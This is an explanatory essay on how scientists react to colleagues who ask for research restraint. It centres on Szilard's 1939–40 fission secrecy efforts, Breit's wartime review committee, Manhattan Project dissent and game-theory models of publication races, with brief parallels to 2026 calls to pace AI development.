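# How technical communities treat insiders who call for research restraint

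## What does it mean for an insider to call for research restraint?

Scientists and engineers sometimes ask their own fields to hold back, for example by keeping a result secret or stopping a kind of experiment. Colleagues have responded to these requests in very different ways. Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on uranium fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). In July 2026, employees of companies building the most capable AI models signed a request for the means to slow their own work. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported 1,134 such signatories on the first day.

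Szilard and the AI company staff were both insiders. An insider has recognised technical standing in a field, or a job in it, and would, unlike an outside critic, give up something under the restraint they propose. Standing is more a matter of degree. In 1939 Szilard had no job or home, but he was the only person who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for more than five years. The French physicists he needed to win over saw mainly two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the same plan more plausible if it had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

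### What insiders ask for

Research restraint means deliberately slowing research, not publishing it, or not doing it at all because of its possible consequences. Requests for restraint take several forms, which require people to give up quite different things.

Secrecy allows research to continue but holds back the results. Individual researchers have practised self-censorship, withholding their own results without legal compulsion, for centuries. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* recounts how the chemist Robert Boyle hid his work on poisons and explosives even from close friends, and how the mathematician Norbert Wiener, after Hiroshima, refused to send an old paper to a researcher at an aircraft company. Szilard wanted a pact between laboratories, which was harder to arrange. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual to establish the date of each discovery,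 but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

A moratorium halts a defined class of work and is meant to last until a set date or until a condition is met. In 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked for one on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until the field had assessed the risks. The condition can be very demanding. An open letter of October 2025, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), "not lifted before" there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. By its wording, that is a moratorium, though it could easily last beyond the signatories' lifetimes.

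Relinquishment is giving up a line of research or a technology with no plan to resume. The word comes from a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who saw no other realistic protection against some future technologies, including AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses Joy's essay in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and distinguishes delaying a technology from withholding it indefinitely. People who would accept a delay often want the technology eventually, so calls for delay and calls for relinquishment attract different allies.

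In the AI debate, pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of development across companies, without necessarily stopping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes its purpose as giving safety research and institutions time to catch up. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the July 2026 signatories wanted the tools for pacing built in case a slowdown became necessary, but were not yet asking for one.

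### Reaction and uptake

How colleagues react to a call for restraint differs from whether they follow it often enough that the two are worth recording separately. Peer reaction is how colleagues treat the proposal and the person who made it, ranging from support through indifference and argument to ridicule or exclusion. Uptake is whether anyone practised the restraint, who did, and for how long.

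| | Colleagues practised the restraint | Colleagues did not practise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm reaction** | Berg's 1974 call to halt recombinant DNA experiments | Szilard's 1939 secrecy pact, as the Paris physicists answered it |
| **Cold reaction** | Szilard's 1940 request that Fermi withhold a measurement | Szilard's 1935 appeal to physicists in Britain |

Berg's request met "considerable buy-in", according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, and laboratories stopped. Szilard's British colleagues in 1935 were cool to his advice and went on as before. The Paris team cabled that the 1939 proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, and then published. A year later Szilard asked Fermi to keep back a measurement of how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, which mattered for building a reactor. By Szilard's account Fermi "really lost his temper".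 But Szilard needed only one person with authority to agree with him, and George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, came round to his view. Pegram asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, and Fermi complied.

Both columns, reaction and uptake, are hard to measure. Reactions survive in letters and memoirs, but politeness can make them look more favorable than they were. The Paris physicists, for example, later recalled several objections that their cable left out. Uptake is hard to count because successful restraint leaves little evidence. Maas points out that technologies nobody built tend to get little attention, and that people looking back often conclude they were never viable. A count of famous cases therefore probably understates how often restraint has held. But Maas's list of candidates, which includes French hovertrains and a Soviet forerunner of the internet,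 needs sorting. A project that ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting is weak evidence about whether a warning can work.

### Why the request strains a scientific community

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) gave the classic account of the rules scientists hold one another to. He called one of them "communism", meaning that findings come out of collaboration and belong to the community. He called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm" and wrote that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. His example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself and whom Aldous Huxley, a layman, thought "selfish and anti-social". Someone who asks a whole field for secrecy is asking everyone in it to break this norm.

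Merton also thought science demands disinterestedness, and Szilard seemed to violate that norm too. He had patented his chain-reaction ideas because a patent was his only means of controlling their use, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. But physicists in Britain suspected him of wanting money.

Merton inferred these rules from what scientists write and what makes them indignant, which is better evidence of their ideals than of their conduct. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports a survey of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and similar molecules. It found that 80 percent rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. But this secrecy protects the author's claim and ends with publication, whereas Szilard's kind had no end in sight.

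The claim matters because, on Merton's account, recognition is the only property a scientist has in a discovery, and it goes to whoever publishes first. *Scooped!* estimates how much recognition scientists lose by coming second. It uses data from an archive where structural biologists must deposit their results before publication, which makes it possible to identify when two teams independently finished the same molecule. Across 1,611 such races, the beaten paper drew 21 percent fewer citations than it otherwise would have, but still received 44 percent of the pair's total. The 822 researchers surveyed guessed that the penalty was 59 percent. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the archive. Fear of losing priority may discourage restraint, but much of that fear is exaggerated.

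Theory also predicts pressure to publish. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) reviews models of credit races in which researchers often do best by publishing partial results early, giving up their lead in exchange for some guaranteed credit. In one of these models, under certain symmetry assumptions, sharing every partial result is the only stable outcome. The pressure is greatest on the most promising work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that protein structures with more potential attract more competitors, who finish them faster and at lower quality. Several teams are likely to be chasing any discovery that could change warfare, so the urge to publish may well be strongest where someone is asking researchers not to.

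Merton's "organized skepticism" tells scientists to suspend judgment and test beliefs against evidence and logic. A warning about a harm that has not happened is hard to support this way, because the decisive evidence would be the harm itself. Szilard anticipated this problem in 1935, when he wrote that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". His British critics thought his proposed chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He was right about the danger, but his colleagues could check only the mechanisms.

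### Two teams and a dangerous result

Even if everyone accepts the danger, that may not be enough to produce restraint. Suppose two teams have found the same dangerous result, and each decides whether to publish without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are what one team gets, counting credit, money and whatever it cares about in the wider world.

| | The other team holds back | The other team publishes |
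|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Publish** | 4 | 1 |

If the other team holds back, a team gets 4 by publishing and 3 by holding back. If the other team publishes, a team gets 1 by publishing and 0 by holding back. A team therefore gets exactly 1 more by publishing, however likely the other team is to hold back. So both teams publish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

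Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the AI companies. Trust does not help, because a team that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by publishing.

Now let both teams come to fear the harm so much that mutual restraint is worth 5 to each, with every other number unchanged. Publishing is still worth 1 + 3*p*, but holding back is worth 5*p*. Holding back pays at least as well when 5*p* ≥ 1 + 3*p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 1/2. (Taking 2 off each of the other three outcomes, and leaving mutual restraint at 3, gives the same threshold, so it makes no difference whether one thinks of safety as a gain or of harm as a loss.)

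The game now has two stable outcomes: both teams hold back or both publish, depending on what each expects the other to do. A team that fully believes in the danger will still publish if it gives its rival a 40 percent chance of holding back, because publishing is then worth 2.2 to it and restraint 2.0. If it puts that chance at 60 percent, it holds back with the same view of the danger, because restraint is then worth 3.0 and publishing 2.8.

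Persuading people of a danger and assuring them about their rivals are separate tasks. Persuasion raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Assurance raises *p*, but this accomplishes nothing until people are persuaded of the danger. More fear reduces the trust required. If mutual restraint is worth *R*, the threshold is 1/(*R* − 3), so at *R* = 7 a 25 percent chance is enough, though the threshold never reaches zero in this example. The Paris physicists in 1939 were neither persuaded nor assured. They thought a bomb was many years off if it was possible at all, and they could scarcely believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact.

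An organiser can also raise the 0, the payoff for being the only one to hold back. Szilard's plan to have journals record the date of each paper would have done this by giving a physicist who kept quiet proof of coming first. If that proof is worth half a point, the required *p* in the second game falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The citation figures suggest that 0 is too low for a short delay anyway, though 85 percent of the beaten projects were published, unlike the work of a team that stays silent indefinitely. Levers such as journal policy, research funding, law or control of a scarce input can raise *p* for both teams at once, because each knows the other is subject to them too.

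More detailed models have a similar structure. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, at an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states think losing control would do little harm, racing is the only stable outcome. As the harm they expect rises, the game can become one they call "Trust", where both prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. When the expected harm is high enough, each pauses whatever the other does. They also find a case that cannot arise between two equal teams, in which the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further in disputing that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the gains from racing to human-level AI may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely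 to race.

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. When danger is high, pacing is the only one, and in between either can happen. Because the firms can observe and respond to each other, the threat of a future race can support restraint now. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a product, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longer that lag, the more tempting it is to race ahead.

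## Why did physicists reject secrecy about fission in 1939 and accept it in 1940?

Szilard began asking physicists for secrecy before there was anything definite to hide. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) would strike a nucleus and knock out two neutrons, which would strike two more nuclei, and so on. He did not know which element would do this, and no experiment suggested that any would. The historian Alex Wellerstein said people were perhaps right to see Szilard in those years as "kind of a crank" (Grace 2014, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

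Weart sees Szilard's secret patent as a means of control, but Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted officials' attention. A secret weapons patent had to go before military and technical officials, who might then pay for experiments. The officials kept the patent secret but did not fund the work.

In 1935 Szilard wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists doubted his physics and suspected that he had patented it for money, but they also found secrecy itself repellent. Even those most worried about the consequences of science believed that cutting off open criticism would both slow and corrupt research.

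Szilard came to agree with his critics about the physics. He asked the British Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work, according to his "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration*. Weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, and he cabled to reinstate the patent.

### The campaign of spring 1939

Fission could sustain a chain reaction if each split released enough new neutrons, but nobody yet knew whether it did. After Fermi answered "Nuts!" to the request for secrecy, his Columbia colleague Isidor Rabi went with Szilard to ask Fermi why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him, he put the chance at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that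 Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. This account relies on Szilard's memory, but it is consistent with how Fermi behaved afterwards.

On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group and was likely to look for the same neutrons. He explained that he might cable in some weeks if physicists in America agreed to stop publication, and that he was writing so that Joliot would understand the cable. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission and asking for help for another Italian refugee, but he did not bring up secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

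Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen these neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group found them independently. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then met Fermi to argue against publishing them. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He was outnumbered two to one, so he arranged for the journal to hold the papers indefinitely.

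When Fermi and Szilard learned of the French note, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, on which the chain reaction depended. He also argued that silence would put pressure on Joliot's team in Paris, since Columbia would know Joliot's results while Joliot would not know Columbia's. This looks optimistic, because Joliot would have been getting the credit, and in the two-team example the team that holds back alone does worst.

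They left the decision to Pegram, and while he deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to arrange the pact. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist close to Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, cabled the proposal to Paris. He also cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett, and Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed, as did Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep any important result from military experts. He went along anyway and drafted a letter telling his Copenhagen institute to consult him before publishing, though he apparently did not post it at once.

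### Why Paris published

Joliot discussed the cable at length with Halban and Lew Kowarski. Hitler alarmed them too, but they expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons. Many physicists shared this view. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that nuclear physicists tended to think the next generation would build it, if anyone did.

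Weart reconstructed the team's reasons from their later recollections. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The team also expected rivals to break the pact and publish first, and Fermi's letter had given them strong reason to think he would. If they came second, they would lose credit and might struggle to raise the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Even if every laboratory kept its word, they doubted that manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The plan also seemed to come only from two refugees.

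The French physicists cabled New York because of a leak to the press. On 24 February Science Service, an American news agency, had announced that Richard Roberts of Tuve's group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were the few neutrons that fission fragments give off seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on their own. But in March the agency wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's, so in Paris it looked as if the secret was out and an American had the credit. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's result was harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

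Joliot published even after this correction, so the leak was probably not decisive. The official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, nevertheless attributes his refusal to a single American letter that went to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the pact. He does not seem to have refused on principle either, since he wrote to Szilard that April that he agreed with the idea of a pact, but that it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question.

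Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. According to Weart, Pegram did not know how many people Szilard's friends had won over. Szilard blamed the decision partly on a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had already spread, but Szilard had told Goldhaber under a pledge of secrecy. Rabi was also worried for Szilard, and warned him that he was alone at Columbia in wanting silence and that this would eventually make his position there impossible.

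On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart holds that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He judges that Szilard's effort to keep such results secret had come "within an inch of success".

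That may be too generous, since the pact could have kept little secret besides the number of neutrons. German chemists had discovered fission, and the idea of a bomb was in the newspapers. By Weart's own list, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons, and they did so without publishing it. Silence in April 1939 might have delayed the government programmes, but probably not for very long.

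### From private favours to a review committee

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union mostly continued. Szilard hoped the American government's new uranium committee would act on secrecy. He suggested paying a salary supplement to young physicists who withheld papers, because they were giving up a chance to make their names. The committee did not take this up. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they felt necessary.

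Szilard had started by withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor and asked the editor not to print them yet. He also used the paper as a threat, telling Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein's letter about this reached the White House. In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Fermi then withheld his results on carbon at Pegram's request.

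In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper about what would happen to ordinary uranium inside a reactor. He predicted that it would turn, in several steps, into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

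Szilard's method worked only if he heard about a paper in time. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in Turner's process, but the two had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was working on a more systematic arrangement. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner had persuaded him of the need for secrecy, and he had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences. He proposed censorship at a meeting of the Academy's research council, in April according to the Smyth Report or around the beginning of June according to Weart. In a telephone interview with Weart (*Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit remembered some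 scepticism at the meeting, including from Lee DuBridge, who later told him that he had been right.

The council set up a general committee on publications, with Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his scheme, an editor who received a doubtful paper on fission sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it to the subcommittee and then told the editor whether to print it. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. The government took no part, and cooperation was voluntary.

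Physicists who complied published later but kept credit for their discoveries. Szilard's 1939 plan had offered the same protection, but without a committee to decide which papers to hold. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, and the *Physical Review* did not print them until after the war (APS News, 2024). Seaborg and McMillan still shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

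Nearly all American physicists went along with the secrecy. Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, and the Smyth Report congratulates scientists on their "complete cooperation". But most American physicists soon moved to war work, and the committee had hardly any papers left to review. Censorship therefore only partly explains why the *Physical Review* went from two issues a month to one, as TIME reported.

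### What had changed in a year

Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that America was now "essentially on a war basis". The German army was then pursuing the remnants of the French army. The war had made the danger more vivid and agreement much easier to reach. In 1939 Szilard had needed physicists in Paris to agree. By the summer of 1940 the European laboratories that worried American authors had mostly stopped publishing, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, so an author mostly had to trust the journals rather than rivals in several countries.

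The request also came from someone with more standing than Szilard, since Breit could write as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee. Szilard's colleagues adopted most of his plan, but Breit recalled consulting Fermi, Wigner and Harold Urey and leaving Szilard off the list because there was some prejudice against him.

Belief in the bomb changed less than one might expect. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, reports that when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited Fermi in the spring of 1941, Fermi was interested in whether a reactor would work and "had no interest in atomic bombs". By then he had kept the carbon result to himself for about a year. Breit's scheme could therefore work without convincing the doubters, perhaps because they gave up so little by complying. But the fall of France, the outcry over neptunium and Breit's letters all came within a few weeks of each other,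 so it is hard to tell which would have been enough alone.

The founders of the arrangement thought its early stages were temporary, but it lasted longer than they intended. Wellerstein told Grace that it developed gradually from self-censorship by individuals into censorship by the journals, then into government secrecy under civilian control and finally, by 1943, into military secrecy. Szilard himself became an outspoken opponent of the Army's rules against discussing work outside one's assignment, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*.

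### Did withholding the carbon result mislead Germany?

Weart thinks that publishing one of the withheld results, a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi and Anderson found in April 1940 that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. German physicists later concluded that it absorbed too many, so they relied on heavy water but never had enough of it.

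Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the experiments using the German reports. The figures below are for absorption by pure carbon, in millibarns, a unit for the effective target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron.

| | Millibarns |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's theoretical prediction, reported by February 1940 | 3.0 |
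| Anderson and Fermi's measurement, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen's measurement, January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Karl-Heinz Höcker's upper limit for a working reactor | 7.8 |
| Modern value | 3.15 |

A German report already contained a prediction of the number that Fermi withheld. If he had published it, Heisenberg's colleagues could have compared Bothe's measurement with an independent one, which might have made them more suspicious of Bothe's result. But they found the main problem without American help.

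Bothe measured the average distance *L* that neutrons diffused through graphite and calculated absorption as 1/(3*N*²*sL*²), where *N* is the density of atoms and *s* is how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Physicists on both sides used a value for *s* that was about a fifth too low, which made absorption look too high. Boron in Bothe's graphite was a larger problem, because boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. He tried to correct for impurities by burning a sample and measuring the ash, but much of the boron escaped in the process. Fermi ran into the same puzzle that January, within two weeks of Bothe. A few months later, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected boron in the German graphite. In February 1942, German army reviewers acknowledged that Bothe's sample had been impure, but they still ruled graphite out because they thought purer graphite was practically impossible to produce.

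Park and colleagues think this was a reasonable judgment. Even with the corrected value for *s*, the German graphite absorbed about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American material. American success depended on an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The German manufacturer, Siemens, had used imported American coke until supplies stopped in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, and German steelmakers were desperate for coke. However, a Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite purified by a heat treatment, which removes many impurities but not boron.

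Weart's claim now looks weak in the case of Germany. He also suggested that the figure could have redirected reactor work in Britain and the Soviet Union, but the German reports are not enough to test that. Turner's plutonium paper may have been the more valuable secret, though perhaps only briefly, since by December 1940, according to the Smyth Report, Cockcroft was recommending that physicists investigate plutonium.

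### Silence as a clue for Soviet physicists

Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who was then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one, according to a short biography by Scientific Russia. In 1940 Flerov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The bookseller Ptak repeats a third-hand story that the lack of any American response to that discovery also made the Soviets suspicious.

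Flerov's inference was correct, but Stalin had other sources. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to intelligence it received after the German invasion of June 1941 about large British and American efforts. According to an archivist's summary of a wartime letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project, both spies and Soviet scientists prompted the small programme that began in late 1942 or early 1943. Flerov was one of those scientists, so the missing articles probably contributed, though it is hard to say how much.

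Open publication had helped Soviet physicists too. In February 1941, Maslov argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) that a chain reaction was possible and that the country should organise military work on it. He based his case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

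## What happened to scientists who opposed weapons work from inside?

In 1940, physicists voluntarily withheld fission papers. By 1944, an army general ran the American bomb project, which had more than 100,000 workers and its own intelligence officers. Anyone inside it who objected had to deal with officials as well as colleagues.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the bomb in Liverpool because he feared that Germany would build one. In January 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that two months later General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he said that James Chadwick, the head of the British team,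 told him in October that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat then decided to leave.

Rotblat asked only for permission to go home. Chadwick warned that this would cause unpleasantness with the Americans, but he gave way. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick dossier claiming that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting a young woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission, for reasons unrelated to the project. But the agents had invented much of the rest and included dates that he could disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

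Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party, but they did not know why he was leaving, so the party is weak evidence of how peers reacted to his decision. From other conversations, he concluded that scientists who shared his motive stayed mostly out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat moved into medical physics and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation, which he had helped to found.

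### The Franck Report and the 1945 petition

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had largely solved their main problems and had more time to think about how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee chaired by James Franck, with Szilard and Seaborg among its members, sent the Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. The committee was asking for restraint in using the bomb, which would not have stopped any research. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement against a nuclear arms race. If no agreement was possible, they thought the United States should still delay revealing the bomb, because other countries would begin racing as soon as they knew it worked. They expected those countries to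 need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the first Soviet test came four years after the report.

Other physicists helped to defeat the proposal. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the report with a covering memo. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, thinks he meant the memo to weaken the report's effect. Compton also sat on the government's four-man scientific panel with Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Within days, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also claimed no special competence in political and military problems, which seems inconsistent with such a firm recommendation.

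Szilard then tried to reach the President. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including Szilard. Gest signed at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he later reported finding about 152 signatures across three versions. Officers stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Teller decided not to circulate it. He later said Oppenheimer had persuaded him that scientists had no business meddling in politics, although Gest notes evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

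Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled on how to use the weapon. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes.

| Preferred course | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 26% |
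| Give a public demonstration but withhold military use | 11% |
| Keep the weapon secret and do not use it in this war | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who handled the petition for the Army, later added 15 and 46 and reported that 61 percent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. Adding 46 and 26 instead gives 72 percent in favour of a demonstration and a new chance to surrender before full use. Both totals include the 46 percent who chose a "military demonstration", a phrase the ballot did not define.

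Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves, and it did not reach the War Secretary's office until 1 August. Truman was abroad, and an aide filed the petition. Groves had meanwhile begun looking for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) shows that he asked Lindemann, Szilard's old employer at Oxford, what Szilard had said when they met in 1943. Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

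The other signers of Szilard's petition had less protection. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, found two official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left the project. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Some could not get a security clearance and others did not want one, so it is hard to say how much of this was punishment. Some dissenters still had official careers. Seaborg later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb in 1947, and Wigner, who had signed the petition, became one of its advisers.

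### Wiener's public refusal

Norbert Wiener was back in an ordinary professorship at MIT when he refused to send his wartime paper to a Boeing engineer. Wiener (1947) published his reply in *A Scientist Rebels*, adding that he did not expect to publish anything more that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the engineer could get the old paper from the government, so his refusal was a "pro forma" protest. The same month, he cancelled a talk on calculating machines because the military was funding the conference. Strand reports in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that this made national news.

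Even sympathetic readers doubted that Wiener's gesture would achieve much. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist weekly, called it honourable but "of limited utility", and conceded that Wiener's critics had the more consistent logic. Wiener chose the main consequences himself. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, describes how he left computer research, where most of the money was military, and turned to artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. Wiener also came to doubt self-censorship, because he expected other researchers to reach the same results soon, perhaps with less concern for the consequences. He decided it was better to warn the public about computers than to keep quiet about them.

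### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Teller and Lawrence wanted the United States to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, and eight of the nine members met at the end of October. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and the members present included Fermi, Rabi and James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had helped to run wartime weapons research. They were the first group of insiders with this much standing to ask for restraint in weapons work.

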